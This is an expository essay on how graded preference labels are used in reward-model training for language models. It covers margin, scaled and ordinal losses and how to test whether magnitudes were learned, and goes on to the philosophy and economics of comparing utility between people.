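For Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023, annotators marked the better of two answers as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better, according to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used six grades: "much better", "better" and "slightly better" for each of the two answers. Annotators could reject both answers as invalid but could not call a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look harder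 for small differences. HelpSteer3-Preference, a 2025 successor with more kinds of task and more languages, has labels from −3 to 3. MultiPref, also from 2025, has two grades, "clear" and "slight", but allows ties.

The instructions for HelpSteer2-Preference define the grades by the type of fault. "Slightly better" is for minor differences in clarity or formatting, or matters of taste, when both answers are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. "Much better" applies if only one answer is correct or only one follows all the instructions. In one example, a user wants a list whose items start with lower-case letters. One answer uses capitals and gets some facts about respiration wrong, so the other is "much better".

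A grade of this kind measures how badly an answer fails its prompt, but not how much the failure matters. An annotator would grade the other answer "much better" whether the error was a wrong drug dose or a wrong release date for a film. If the health service and the writing company in Whitfill and Slocum's proof both followed these instructions, their grades would be identical, as their choices are. The two developers' grades could differ only if annotators were instructed to grade how much each difference mattered to the user.

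### How well annotators agree

Three to five people judged most pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues measured how well these annotators agreed using weighted Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement on the raw labels was 0.489, which is only moderate.

To get cleaner data, they kept the three most similar labels for each pair and discarded the 10% of pairs where even those three differed by more than two points. This raised kappa to 0.843. They then averaged the three labels, rounded to the nearest whole number, and dropped the 22% of samples where the result was 0. This left 7,118 pairs and raised kappa to 0.878.

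That last figure is high largely because the researchers had removed the disagreements, so it doesn't show that a new annotator would agree with the others so well. The filtering helped with learning which answer was better. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs with widely spread ratings, the score of one of their strongest reward models on a standard test fell from 93.7 to 92.7. But filtering is less suitable for learning how much better an answer was. If two people find the first answer slightly better and one finds the second slightly better, the average is −0.33, which rounds to 0, and the pair is removed, even though all three thought the difference was small, which is useful evidence about its size.

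Averaging also treats the labels as equally spaced numbers. Because annotators cannot choose 0, moving from "slightly better" to "slightly worse" counts as two steps, while moving from "slightly better" to "better" counts as one, though nobody asked the annotators whether the first change seemed twice as large.

The preference labels do fit the same annotators' helpfulness ratings. Annotators rated each answer on a five-point scale before comparing the two, and the difference between the ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the final preference label. When the ratings were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases, so the comparison picked up differences that the ratings missed.

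### What an ordering of differences can establish

Grades put differences between answers in order: if one answer is "much better" than its rival and another is "slightly better" than its own, the first difference is presumably larger. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 proof by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that a complete ordering of differences is enough for cardinal utility. If the woman looking for a flat can compare any two differences, and her comparisons meet certain conditions, they determine her utilities except for the choice of zero and unit, without her having to consider gambles or money.

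To see why this might work, suppose the worst flat has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. She looks for a flat where the improvement from the worst flat to this one equals the improvement from this one to the best, so its utility must be 0.5. Repeating the search in each half gives flats at 0.25 and 0.75, and further searches can find any flat's utility as precisely as she likes. The proof therefore requires enough flats to find these midpoints, differences that add up consistently, and no difference that is infinitely larger than another.

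Three grades give much less information than this. Suppose she calls flat A slightly better than B, and B much better than C. We can now rule out the utilities 1, 0.1 and 0, which we couldn't do from her choices between flats. But we learn only that the gap between A and B is smaller than the gap between B and C, so B's utility is above 0.5. We could have learned the same thing from her response to the agent's coin toss. If we also knew that "slightly better" meant a difference of at most 0.3 on her scale, we could place B between 0.7 and 1, but annotators don't report where their grades begin and end.

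The grades are not distances, even if we number them 1, 2 and 3. If three responses are close, an annotator could find A slightly better than B, B slightly better than C, and A slightly better than C. Her labels are consistent, but all three are 1, and if they were distances, the label for A over C would be 2.

The top grade has no upper limit, so it does not distinguish a serious error from a catastrophic one. Most prompts in these datasets also have only one pair of answers, so there are no intermediate answers for dividing a large difference into smaller ones.

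### Three ways to train on a grade

A reward model needs numbers, so developers have to convert the grades. Let d be the current lead of the preferred answer over the rejected one, let m be the number for the grade, and let σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). Wang and colleagues compared three penalties, or losses:

- plain Bradley–Terry: −ln σ(d)
- margin: −ln σ(d − m)
- scaled: −m × ln σ(d)

The plain penalty ignores the grade. Meta introduced the margin version for Llama 2, with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four grades in one version. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled version. They used 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better", which gives these penalties:

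| Current lead (d) | Grade (m) | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the third row, the model scores the right answer one point higher than the wrong one, but the annotators thought it was much better. The margin penalty is 2.13, about the same as in plain training when the model scores the wrong answer two points higher. It drops to 0.69, the plain penalty for a tie, only when the right answer's lead reaches 3. The margin therefore sets a rough target for the size of the lead. The developer chooses the targets of 3, 2 and 1. With 10, 3 and 1, the reward model would learn different distances from the same judgements.

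Scaling instead multiplies the plain penalty by the grade, which has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data. If the model could fit each pair separately, the weights would not change which lead was best, since a wider lead always lowers the plain penalty, whether it counts once or three times. The weights matter when the model can improve on one pair only by getting worse on another. Scaling therefore uses strength as a measure of a pair's importance, without assuming that the lead for a "much better" answer should be three times the lead for a "slightly better" one.

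The weights are still arbitrary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scheme from another reward model, INF-ORM, in which "much better" counts 10 times as much as "slightly better" and "better" counts 3 times as much. The ratios in both schemes are far below the one in Whitfill and Slocum's example, in which a medical correction is worth 500 times as much as a bit of tidying.

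A fourth approach, which Afsharrad and colleagues call soft labels, converts each grade into a probability, for example 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades. The penalty is lowest when the lead equals the log-odds of that probability, which gives leads of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. These targets are exact, but somebody has to make up the probabilities they are based on.

### Whether the grades improved training

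Adding margins produced small improvements in early experiments. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024), GPT-4 rather than people assigned the grades, and using them as margins raised accuracy by 1.3 points on one test set and 0.9 on another. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that margins calculated from the preference data, rather than from grades, helped mainly with answers that were easy to tell apart.

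Wang and colleagues tested all three penalties on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is right if it scores the better answer higher. Using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they got overall scores of 91.5 with the plain penalty, 91.5 with the margin and 92.7 with scaling. When they started from a model they had already trained on helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7.

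Scaling scored higher both times, but the differences are small. Wang and colleagues reported no margins of error for these scores, and they used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report. Training on the helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0, slightly higher than scaled training from scratch. Scaling also had almost no advantage when they used the same three penalties to train chatbots directly by DPO. The chatbots scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, each with a margin of error of about three points.

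Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3 because it helped less at larger scale. He adds that most developers who collect grades reduce them to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

Later results don't clearly favor either scaling or the margin. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested them on two benchmarks, for twelve comparisons in total. Scaling did better in seven and the margin in five.

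Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained chatbots on HelpSteer3 by DPO with and without margins of 1, 2 and 3. A separate reward model compared their answers to 800 new prompts. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained with margins won 50.6% of comparisons against the one trained without them, which is indistinguishable from a tie. At 8 billion parameters, it won 54.8% (95% confidence interval 51.4 to 58.2). But SimPO, an existing method that adjusts for answer length and doesn't use the preference-strength grades, won 58.9% against the same model trained without margins.

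Khorasani and colleagues' own method had a win rate of 65.3%. It adjusts for length, uses the margins, and adds a number for each prompt that makes training more or less sensitive to leads that miss their margin. Setting this number to 1 for every prompt reduced the win rate to 56.6%, so most of the improvement over plain DPO depended on varying the sensitivity between prompts. The grades may have contributed to this indirectly, because the researchers estimated each prompt's number by comparing leads with margins. They warn that the number may reflect unclear prompts or errors in their preliminary models, as well as annotators' uncertainty.

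### Learning the cut-offs from data

Afsharrad and colleagues avoid choosing numbers for the grades by estimating where one grade ends and the next begins. They use an ordered logit model, a standard statistical tool for ordered categories. If d is now the first answer's lead over the second and c_k is the upper cut-off for grade k, the probability of a grade no higher than k is

P(grade ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c_k − d))

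Suppose a difference in scores counts as "slightly better" from 0.5, "better" from 1.5 and "much better" from 3, with the same cut-offs in the other direction. If the first answer scores 1 point higher than the second, the model predicts "much better" with a probability of 12%, "better" with 26%, "slightly better" with 24% and no difference with 20%. The remaining 18% is the probability that the annotator prefers the second answer. Training adjusts the scores and the cut-offs together to fit the labels as closely as possible.

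The version with symmetrical cut-offs had the highest average in seven of the twelve comparisons, none of which included plain training. In a separate test with one of the language models, this version made 282 errors on RewardBench, while a plain Bradley–Terry model made 433. That difference is stronger evidence that grades can help than the small gains from margins and scaling, though it comes from a single language model and dataset.

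The distances still depend on a formula. The cut-offs are in units of the noise in people's labels, just as Bradley–Terry scores are in units of the noise in their choices. If annotators are more erratic on some prompts, the same real difference will look smaller there. Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that if the scores and cut-offs fit every label, multiplying them all by any number above 1 reduces the penalty. They therefore add a second penalty that keeps the cut-offs small, and its strength affects the unit.

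This affects one of their most striking results. When the plain model ranked two answers wrongly, the wrong answer led by 3.83 points on average, compared with 0.50 for the ordinal model. They take this to mean that the ordinal model is much less confident when it is wrong. That may be true, but a model that scores on a smaller scale will have smaller errors in points even if it is just as confident. A fair comparison would first put both sets of scores on a common scale.

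### Ranking strength within groups

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, assumes only that signs of preference strength can be compared within a suitable group, such as one annotator's judgements. One person may call a preference clear when another would call it slight, but each person probably uses the words in roughly the same way from one pair to the next. The method uses neither numbers for the grades nor cut-offs.

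The method sorts the comparisons in a group from strongest to weakest and adds an imaginary comparison with a lead of 0 at the bottom. Training then maximizes the probability of this ranking under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. The model fills the places from the top, and the probability that a remaining comparison comes next is proportional to e^d, where d is its lead.

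Suppose an annotator had one clear and one slight preference, and the reward model gives the preferred answers leads of 2 and 1 respectively. The probability of the right ranking is

e² / (e² + e¹ + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + 1) = 0.49

If the leads were reversed, the probability would be only 0.22. The penalty is minus the logarithm of this probability, so it would rise from 0.72 to 1.53. The imaginary comparison at the bottom keeps the leads positive, and in a group with only one real comparison the method reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry.

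Kaufmann and colleagues compared three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model 30 times with each signal, using one randomly chosen person's preference for each pair. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

| Source of the strength ranking | Average score on RewardBench 2 |
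|---|---|
| None (plain Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| The annotator's own label, "clear" or "slight" | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

Using the annotators' own labels improved results by 0.6 points over plain training, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). The labels did much better than random rankings, so they probably contain some information, though the random rankings also covered more of the data. With only two grades, the method can rank a clear preference above a slight one but cannot rank two slight ones. Because slight preferences were more common, a third of the comparisons were left unpaired and added no information about strength.

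Response time did no better than random rankings. Psychologists have found that people choose between foods more quickly when one option is clearly better, which is the reason for using response time to measure preference strength. But MultiPref's annotators also had to rate each answer on several qualities and explain their preference, and the recorded time included all of that. Their times correlated much more strongly with the length of the text (typically 0.47 for a single annotator) than with how far the four annotators agreed (−0.08). Response time might work better in a study where people only press a button to choose.

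### What agreement measures

Of the three, only agreement gave a clear improvement, 3.0 points over plain training. Training with it also matched plain training on the full dataset with about 30% fewer pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues calculated agreement by counting a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracting the total for one answer from the total for the other, and dividing by four. If three people clearly prefer the first answer and one slightly prefers the second, agreement is (3 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.625. If all four slightly prefer the first, it is 0.5.

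The measure thus combines stated strength with the number of people on each side. Part of its advantage over a single person's label may come from averaging four people's labels, which reduces noise but costs four times as much. The gain also depended on how the model used the scores. When Kaufmann and colleagues turned the same scores into soft labels, the gain was only 0.5 points and not statistically significant. When they shuffled half of the strength values, the ranking method did worse than plain training, except in a version that ranked only two comparisons at a time.

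Agreement is also a doubtful measure of how much a difference matters. Counting how many of four people prefer an answer measures, on a small scale, how often people choose it, so Whitfill and Slocum's objection still applies. All four annotators may clearly prefer the answer without a spelling mistake, even if the mistake matters little to them. If two people clearly prefer a long answer and two clearly prefer a short one, agreement is 0, although all four care which one they get. A developer who wants to predict the majority's choice reliably may be right to give such a pair little influence, but would be wrong to conclude that the choice has little effect on anyone's welfare.

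### Testing whether a model has learned magnitudes

Most of these results are accuracy figures, which depend only on whether the model gives the better answer the higher score. Suppose the true utilities of three flats are 1, 0.9 and 0, and a model scores them 1, 0.1 and 0. Its accuracy would be 100% because it ranks every pair correctly, even though its score for the middle flat is far too low.

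Information about strength can improve accuracy without making the distances between scores right. If A is much better than C but only slightly better than B, then B is probably better than C, even if nobody compared them. A gain on RewardBench may therefore mean only that the grades helped the model rank responses. Afsharrad and colleagues found that moving labels by one grade, even every label, hardly affected their method's RewardBench average, which stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. They present this as robustness to annotators' errors, but it also means that a good score is weak evidence that the grades were accurate.

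Kaufmann and colleagues therefore propose a separate measure, the Pearson distance correlation. For every pair of items, it takes the size of the true difference in utility and the size of the predicted difference, ignoring which item is better, and calculates the correlation between them:

correlation of |u(x) − u(y)| with |r(x) − r(y)|

where u is the true utility and r is the model's score. For the three flats, the true differences are 0.1, 0.9 and 1, while the predicted ones are 0.9, 0.1 and 1. Their correlation is −0.32, despite the perfect ranking. A model that gave the flats 0, 0.1 and 1 would get every choice wrong and still have a correlation of 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Changing the zero or unit of the scores does not affect it, which makes it suitable for an interval scale.

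In simulations where response times reflected differences in utility, ResponseRank raised this correlation from 0.53 to 0.68 when choices followed the Bradley–Terry model. When choices and times came from a psychological model of decision-making with noisier times, the correlation rose only from 0.50 to 0.56. Shuffling the response times lowered it to about 0.25 in both cases. So the method can recover distances better than plain training if the indicator of preference strength is informative.

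Nobody knows the true utilities of real chatbot answers, so Kaufmann and colleagues did not report this correlation for MultiPref. They suggest training a Bradley–Terry model on a whole dataset and treating its scores as the truth when testing models trained on smaller parts of it. This would show how efficiently a method learns what Bradley–Terry would find with more data. But it would assume that how often people choose one answer over another reflects how strongly they prefer it, which is the assumption in doubt.

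Predicting new labels is a more direct test. On 448 pairs that Afsharrad and colleagues had kept out of training, their model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Fitting cut-offs to ordinary margin, scaled or soft-label models after training gave at most 16.1% and 48.7%. These scores are easier to reach because most differences in the data are small. In Wang and colleagues' data, 22% of the labels average 0 and another 33% are "slightly better" in either direction. If the test pairs are similar, always predicting no difference would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one grade 55% of the time, which the model improves on, though its predictions are still far from precise.

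Researchers could also ask people to compare differences directly. Kaufmann and colleagues mention DistQ, an existing method in which people see two pairs and say which one is easier to tell apart. These judgments order the differences without any grades, as Suppes and Winet's proof requires. But a misspelling is easier to spot than a subtly wrong drug dose, so to measure strength of preference, researchers would have to ask in which pair getting the better answer matters more.

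## Comparing magnitudes between people

Suppose a pain clinic has one free place, which could go to Ana or Ben, and a researcher has measured both people's preferences perfectly. Each person's scale runs from 0 for the worst outcome in the survey to 1 for the best. The place would move Ana up by 0.4 or Ben up by 0.5, and whoever misses out would stay where they are. If the distance from 0 to 1 matters equally to both of them, giving the place to Ben does more good. If it matters twice as much to Ana, her gain is worth 0.8 on Ben's scale, and giving the place to her does more good. The two choices do equal good if the distance matters 1.25 times as much to Ana as to Ben.

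Asking Ana and Ben more questions about their own lives would make the 0.4 and the 0.5 more precise, but it would not show how the two ranges compare, because doubling all of Ana's utilities would change none of her answers.

### What a social ranking can use

In 1970 Amartya Sen classified welfare numbers by how much they allow us to compare between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines each class by the changes that leave the information in the numbers intact:

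| Assumption | Changes that lose no information | What we can compare between people |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal without comparison | Replace x with aᵢx + bᵢ, where each person i has a separate aᵢ and bᵢ | Nothing |
| Comparable units | Replace x with ax + bᵢ, where a is the same for everyone | Gains and losses |
| Full comparability | Replace x with ax + b, where a and b are the same for everyone | Gains, losses and who is better off |

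If a change to people's welfare numbers loses no information, it should not change the ranking of options. Ranking by total welfare therefore requires units that are comparable between people, as it did for the couple choosing a flat. A rule that favours the worst-off person requires comparable levels of welfare, because adding 5 to only Ana's numbers can change who counts as worst off.

Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when welfare is measured on cardinal scales but can't be compared between people. No rule for combining people's welfare numbers into a group ranking can then meet all of Arrow's conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, have no dictator, and produce a complete ranking without cycles, whatever the welfare numbers are. It must also rank any two options using only people's numbers for those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant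 alternatives.

The impossibility result depends largely on the last condition. If Ana's number for B is set at 0, her number for A is 0.4. Multiplying by 10 and adding 3 turns these into 7 for A and 3 for B, and multiplying by 0.1 turns them into 0.04 and 0. When the rule can use only two numbers per person, a permitted change can turn any gap into any other gap in the same direction. The rule can then use only the fact that Ana prefers A, and Arrow's impossibility proof applies. Under these conditions, even a perfect cardinal measure of each person adds nothing. To use it, we must either assume something about how people's units compare or let the rule use more than the two options.

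### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 appears to justify adding up utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three conditions:

- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
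- If a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Harsanyi proved that overall good is then a sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, provided we choose each person's scale suitably.

To see where the sum comes from, suppose one outcome gives Ana a utility of 1 and Ben 0, another gives Ana 0 and Ben 1, and a compromise gives each of them 0.5. A fair coin toss between the two unequal outcomes gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so the toss and the compromise are equally good for both people. They must then be equally good overall, so the value of the compromise is the average of the values of the two unequal outcomes. Applying this reasoning to every possible lottery leaves only weighted sums. Someone who cares about equality may deny that the toss and the compromise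 are equally good overall, because the toss is certain to leave one person with nothing.

The theorem does not determine whether the clinic should choose A or B. B wins if Ana and Ben have equal weights, and A wins if Ana's weight is twice Ben's. Both rankings satisfy all three conditions. Greaves accepts this criticism and agrees that Harsanyi showed at most that options should be ranked by a weighted sum of utilities. Harsanyi also imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society and chooses what is best for herself. But to choose between A and B, this observer would have to know how a gain in Ana's life compares with a gain in Ben's.

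Sen and John Weymark also objected that the utilities that explain people's choices among gambles may not measure well-being, even within one person. The same objection applies to the standard gamble. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. One policy gives Ana a well-being of 0.81 and Ben 0.01, for a total of 0.82. Another gives them 0.36 each, for a total of 0.72. A utilitarian would choose the first policy, but Harsanyi's sum of utilities is higher for the second, at 1.2 compared with 1.0. Maximizing that sum would therefore give extra weight to people who are badly off, which utilitarianism does not do.

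Greaves replies that the objection assumes a precise scale of well-being that exists independently of gambles. She thinks that before decision theory, the word "well-being" probably did not refer to one such scale. On her view, Harsanyi was therefore free to make the word precise using choices under risk, and the dispute is about what the word means. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers a different reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse. He concedes that it identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but finds it inadequate on normative grounds. Whoever is right, the weights remain unsettled. Greaves's defence concerns the spacing of outcomes on each person's own scale, and she sets aside comparisons between people.

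Researchers who train AI systems have started to use the theorem. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite it as a reason to consider only weighted sums of users' utilities, and they let a planner choose the weights. Their model allows one user's utilities to be larger than another's, but they assume, as Gölz and colleagues do, that the same logistic formula links every user's utilities to their choices.

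### The unit hidden in each format

Adding up answers from different people requires treating something as equal for all of them, and the natural choice is different for each format.

| Format | What counts the same for everyone |
|---|---|
| Standard gamble and time trade-off | The distance from being dead to full health |
| Rating scale | The distance between the ends of the line |
| Willingness to pay | One dollar |
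| Preference-strength label | A difference that people call "much better" |
| Plain choice | One comparison |

Two arguments for using dead and full health are that everyone can understand both outcomes and that the rule gives no advantage to people who are rich or who express themselves forcefully. But the rule can penalise people for enjoying life. Suppose Ana and Ben have equally bad migraines, and dying would be twice as great a loss for Ana because she has more to live for. If the migraines cost Ben 0.2 of his distance from dead to full health, they cost Ana only 0.1 of hers. A health service that added up these values would count curing Ben as twice as valuable as curing Ana.

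A rating scale gives everyone the same range of answers, whatever their income or attitude to risk. But people must decide for themselves what its ends mean. A nurse who has treated severe burns may imagine a much worse state than a student does when they read "worst imaginable health". She may then rate the same back pain higher on the scale, even though it hurts her just as much as it hurts the student.

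A dollar is the easiest unit to check, because a researcher can ask people to hand it over. It also buys roughly the same things for everyone in the same place. The main objection to using it is that giving up a dollar reduces a rich person's welfare less than a poor person's.

People learn phrases like "much better" from one another and use them to be understood, so the meanings are unlikely to differ wildly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that some people grade more severely than others, so a lenient judge's A may indicate no more quality than a tough judge's B. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki propose using the median grade instead of an average, so that grades of A, B, B, E and E give a B. This avoids assigning numbers to the grades and gives people less reason to exaggerate, because someone whose grade is already above the median can't raise the result by grading higher.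 The median still requires an A to mean the same thing to everyone.

Combining plain choices from different people also implicitly assumes a common unit of preference strength. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard reward-model training treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. This gives every comparison the same influence, much as an election gives every voter one vote. Equal influence prevents anyone from gaining weight by claiming to care more, but it also means that people who barely care can outvote people who care a great deal.

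### Equal ranges as a fairness rule

Setting everyone's range to the same length is easier to defend as a way of treating people fairly than as a measurement of welfare. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, apply this approach to electricity grids. On sunny days, solar panels can produce more power than the local grid can carry, so the grid operator must tell some households to produce less. The operator cannot know how much an extra kilowatt is worth to each household.

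Matt and colleagues recommend the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. For each household, the operator sets a fallback and a best case, such as what the household could produce if it had the grid to itself. The rule then gives every household the largest possible equal fraction of the distance between the two. Suppose one household could produce 10 kilowatts and another 4, the fallback is zero, and the grid can carry 7 in total. Each household may then produce half of its maximum, or 5 and 2 kilowatts. Doubling one household's utilities would not change its fraction, so the rule does not require comparing units between households. It avoids Sen's impossibility because it uses the fallback and the best case as well as the options being ranked, which relaxes the independence condition.

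This rule equalises people's shares of their ranges, while the comparison of 0.4 with 0.5 in the clinic would add them up. Both rules treat a full range as equally important for everyone, so both are open to two objections.

One problem is that ranges depend on which outcomes are on the list. If the researcher adds an outcome that Ana dreads and her range doubles, the place in the clinic covers only 0.2 of her range instead of 0.4, although it helps her just as much. If the list includes only whether Ana keeps her leg and whether Ben keeps his hat, the rule treats the leg and the hat as equally important. The assumption that ranges are equal is therefore more plausible if the list covers a wide variety of outcomes in each person's life.

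The other objection concerns expensive tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares someone content with cheap food with someone satisfied only by caviar. If both people's preferences are scaled to equal ranges, the cheap meal counts as being as good for the first person as the caviar is for the second. This may be unfair, since the person with expensive tastes then has a claim to far more resources.

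### Different units can reverse the decision

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask when people's utilities can share a unit at all. Their unit is a change in the world, such as an extra dollar, that we can describe without mentioning anyone's preferences. Let φₜ(x) be what situation x becomes after t units of this change. A person's utility u is measured in that unit if

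u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every situation and every feasible amount. People's utilities are comparable if the same change satisfies this equation for all of them. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who uses only comparisons of gains and losses in such a unit, treats everyone alike and otherwise meets conditions like Arrow's must rank options by total utility.

The total depends on which change the planner chooses as the unit. Suppose Ana and Ben agree about which outcomes are best and worst. If the unit moves some probability from the worst outcome to the best, it is worth the same fraction of each person's range, so the ranges count equally and B has the higher total. If the unit is instead a small chance of a free holiday, worth 0.01 of Ana's range and 0.02 of Ben's, the place in the clinic is worth 40 units to Ana and 25 to Ben, so A has the higher total.

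A third kind of unit scales the probability of every outcome except the worst up or down by the same proportion. Each unit then multiplies everyone's utility, measured from the worst outcome, by the same factor. With this kind of unit, the planner should choose the option with the highest product of utilities, a rule named after John Nash. Suppose Ana starts at 0.2 and Ben at 0.5. Option A raises Ana to 0.6, giving 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and option B raises Ben to 1.0, giving 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20. The planner therefore chooses A, although Ana's gain from A is still 0.4 and Ben's gain from B is still 0.5. Caradonna and Raines prove that when people's preferences among gambles are varied enough, the only possible common units are shifts of probability, these proportional changes, and combinations of the two.

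Caradonna and Raines show that money values can fail their test for a common unit. In one of their examples, three households with incomes of 1, 1 and 2 spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their income on one good and the rest on another. A government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. If the unit is a proportional increase in everything a household consumes, the households lose 0.65 in total when the first good is taxed and 0.88 when the second is. If the government instead measures each household's welfare by the money needed to reach it at fixed prices, the losses are 1.55 and 1.31, so taxing the second good becomes the better choice. This happens because the richest household buys mostly the first good, and its losses count for more in the money total.

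Their theory rules out some sums but does not determine which of the remaining units to use. They say that choice requires further economic or moral considerations, and they do not claim that comparable utilities reflect what people feel. A common unit also requires a change that benefits everyone, so none exists if every change that helps Ana hurts Ben.

### One question per person

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that asking each person for a single comparison is enough to find the option with the highest average utility, provided that utility depends in a simple way on known features of the options and the researcher can vary those features freely. Gölz and colleagues instead allowed people to have any utilities between 0 and 1, and found that relying on one comparison per person can lose much of the available utility.

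A list of numbers φ describes each option's features, and a list of weights θ describes how much a person cares about each feature. Her utility for an option is θ · φ, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. When she compares two options, only the difference between their features matters. If q is the first option's features minus the second's, she prefers the first option when θ · q is positive.

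The researcher gives each person a comparison with a randomly chosen direction for q. The directions a person accepts cluster around θ. If she answered many such questions, the average of the directions she accepted, counting refusals as zero, would be a fixed multiple of θ. If many people each answer one question, the same average gives that multiple of the population's average θ. Multiplying the average θ by an option's features gives the option's average utility. The number of people needed grows only in proportion to the number of features.

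One comparison per person does not show how much people disagree. Suppose half the population wants long answers and the other half wants short ones equally strongly. Every comparison splits people 50–50, as it would if they disagreed about humour instead. Two comparisons per person distinguish these cases because they show which choices go together. Ge and colleagues prove that two are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, so a planner can also take inequality into account. One comparison is also enough if people say whether they strongly prefer one option, for almost any cut-off for "strongly".

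These results assume unlimited data, and the samples required in practice may be enormous. With two comparisons per person, the upper bound on the number of people needed to estimate the distribution's skew grows with roughly the eleventh power of the number of features. Ge and colleagues give no bound for graded answers.

More important for comparisons between people, they give every θ a length of one, so the squares of each person's weights add up to 1. They do this because the length can't be estimated from comparisons. Suppose Ana cares only about accuracy and Ben only about warmth, so their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Option A raises accuracy by 0.4 and option B raises warmth by 0.5. The average weights are (0.5, 0.5), so A is worth 0.20 on average and B is worth 0.25. If Ana actually cares twice as much, her weights are (2, 0) and A is worth 0.40 on average, more than B. But she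 would answer every comparison the same way as before, so the method would still choose B.

If options can differ by the same amount in every direction, a length of one also gives everyone the same distance between their best and worst options. The method therefore assumes a form of equal ranges. Its "average utility" is the average after this adjustment.

A graded answer would reveal the length of θ if everyone used the same cut-off, as Ge and colleagues assume. Suppose people say "strongly" when the difference in utility is at least 0.3. A difference worth 0.2 to Ana with weights of (1, 0) is worth 0.4 to her with weights of (2, 0), so she would call her preference strong only with the larger weights. But if her cut-off were also twice as high, at 0.6, she would give the same answers as she did with the smaller weights. Her grades alone therefore can't show whether she cares more or has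 a lower cut-off for saying "strongly".

### Correcting for how people use a scale

Researchers can try to measure such differences in how people use words and numbers, for example by asking everyone to rate the same vignettes (short descriptions of imaginary people). Suppose Ana rates three imaginary patients at 20, 50 and 80, while Ben rates them at 40, 50 and 60. If both picture the patients the same way, Ben uses only a third as much of the scale. The researcher can correct for this by tripling the distance of each of Ben's ratings from 50. Now suppose treatment moves Ana's rating of her own health from 30 to 70 and Ben's from 45 to 60. Ana seems to gain more, 40 points against 15, but after the correction Ben moves from 35 to 80, a gain of 45.

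King, Murray and colleagues (2004) used vignettes in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* to compare how much political influence people in China and Mexico thought they had. Chinese respondents reported more influence than Mexican respondents in the raw answers. But more than 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below the imaginary person with the least influence in the vignettes, and using the vignettes to correct the answers reversed the order of the two countries.

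Calibration questions work similarly but have the same objective answer for everyone. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) put such questions to about 3,350 online workers in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. They found substantial differences in how people used the scale, related to characteristics such as age and education. Correcting for these differences changed the conclusions of some standard analyses of well-being but not others.

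Both methods can remove differences that come only from answering habits, but vignettes can also remove real differences. If Ben rates the patient in severe pain at 40 because pain bothers him less, tripling his distances makes his own pain look as bad as Ana's. A question about something neutral, such as the shade of a grey circle, avoids this problem but shows only how he turns his perceptions into numbers.

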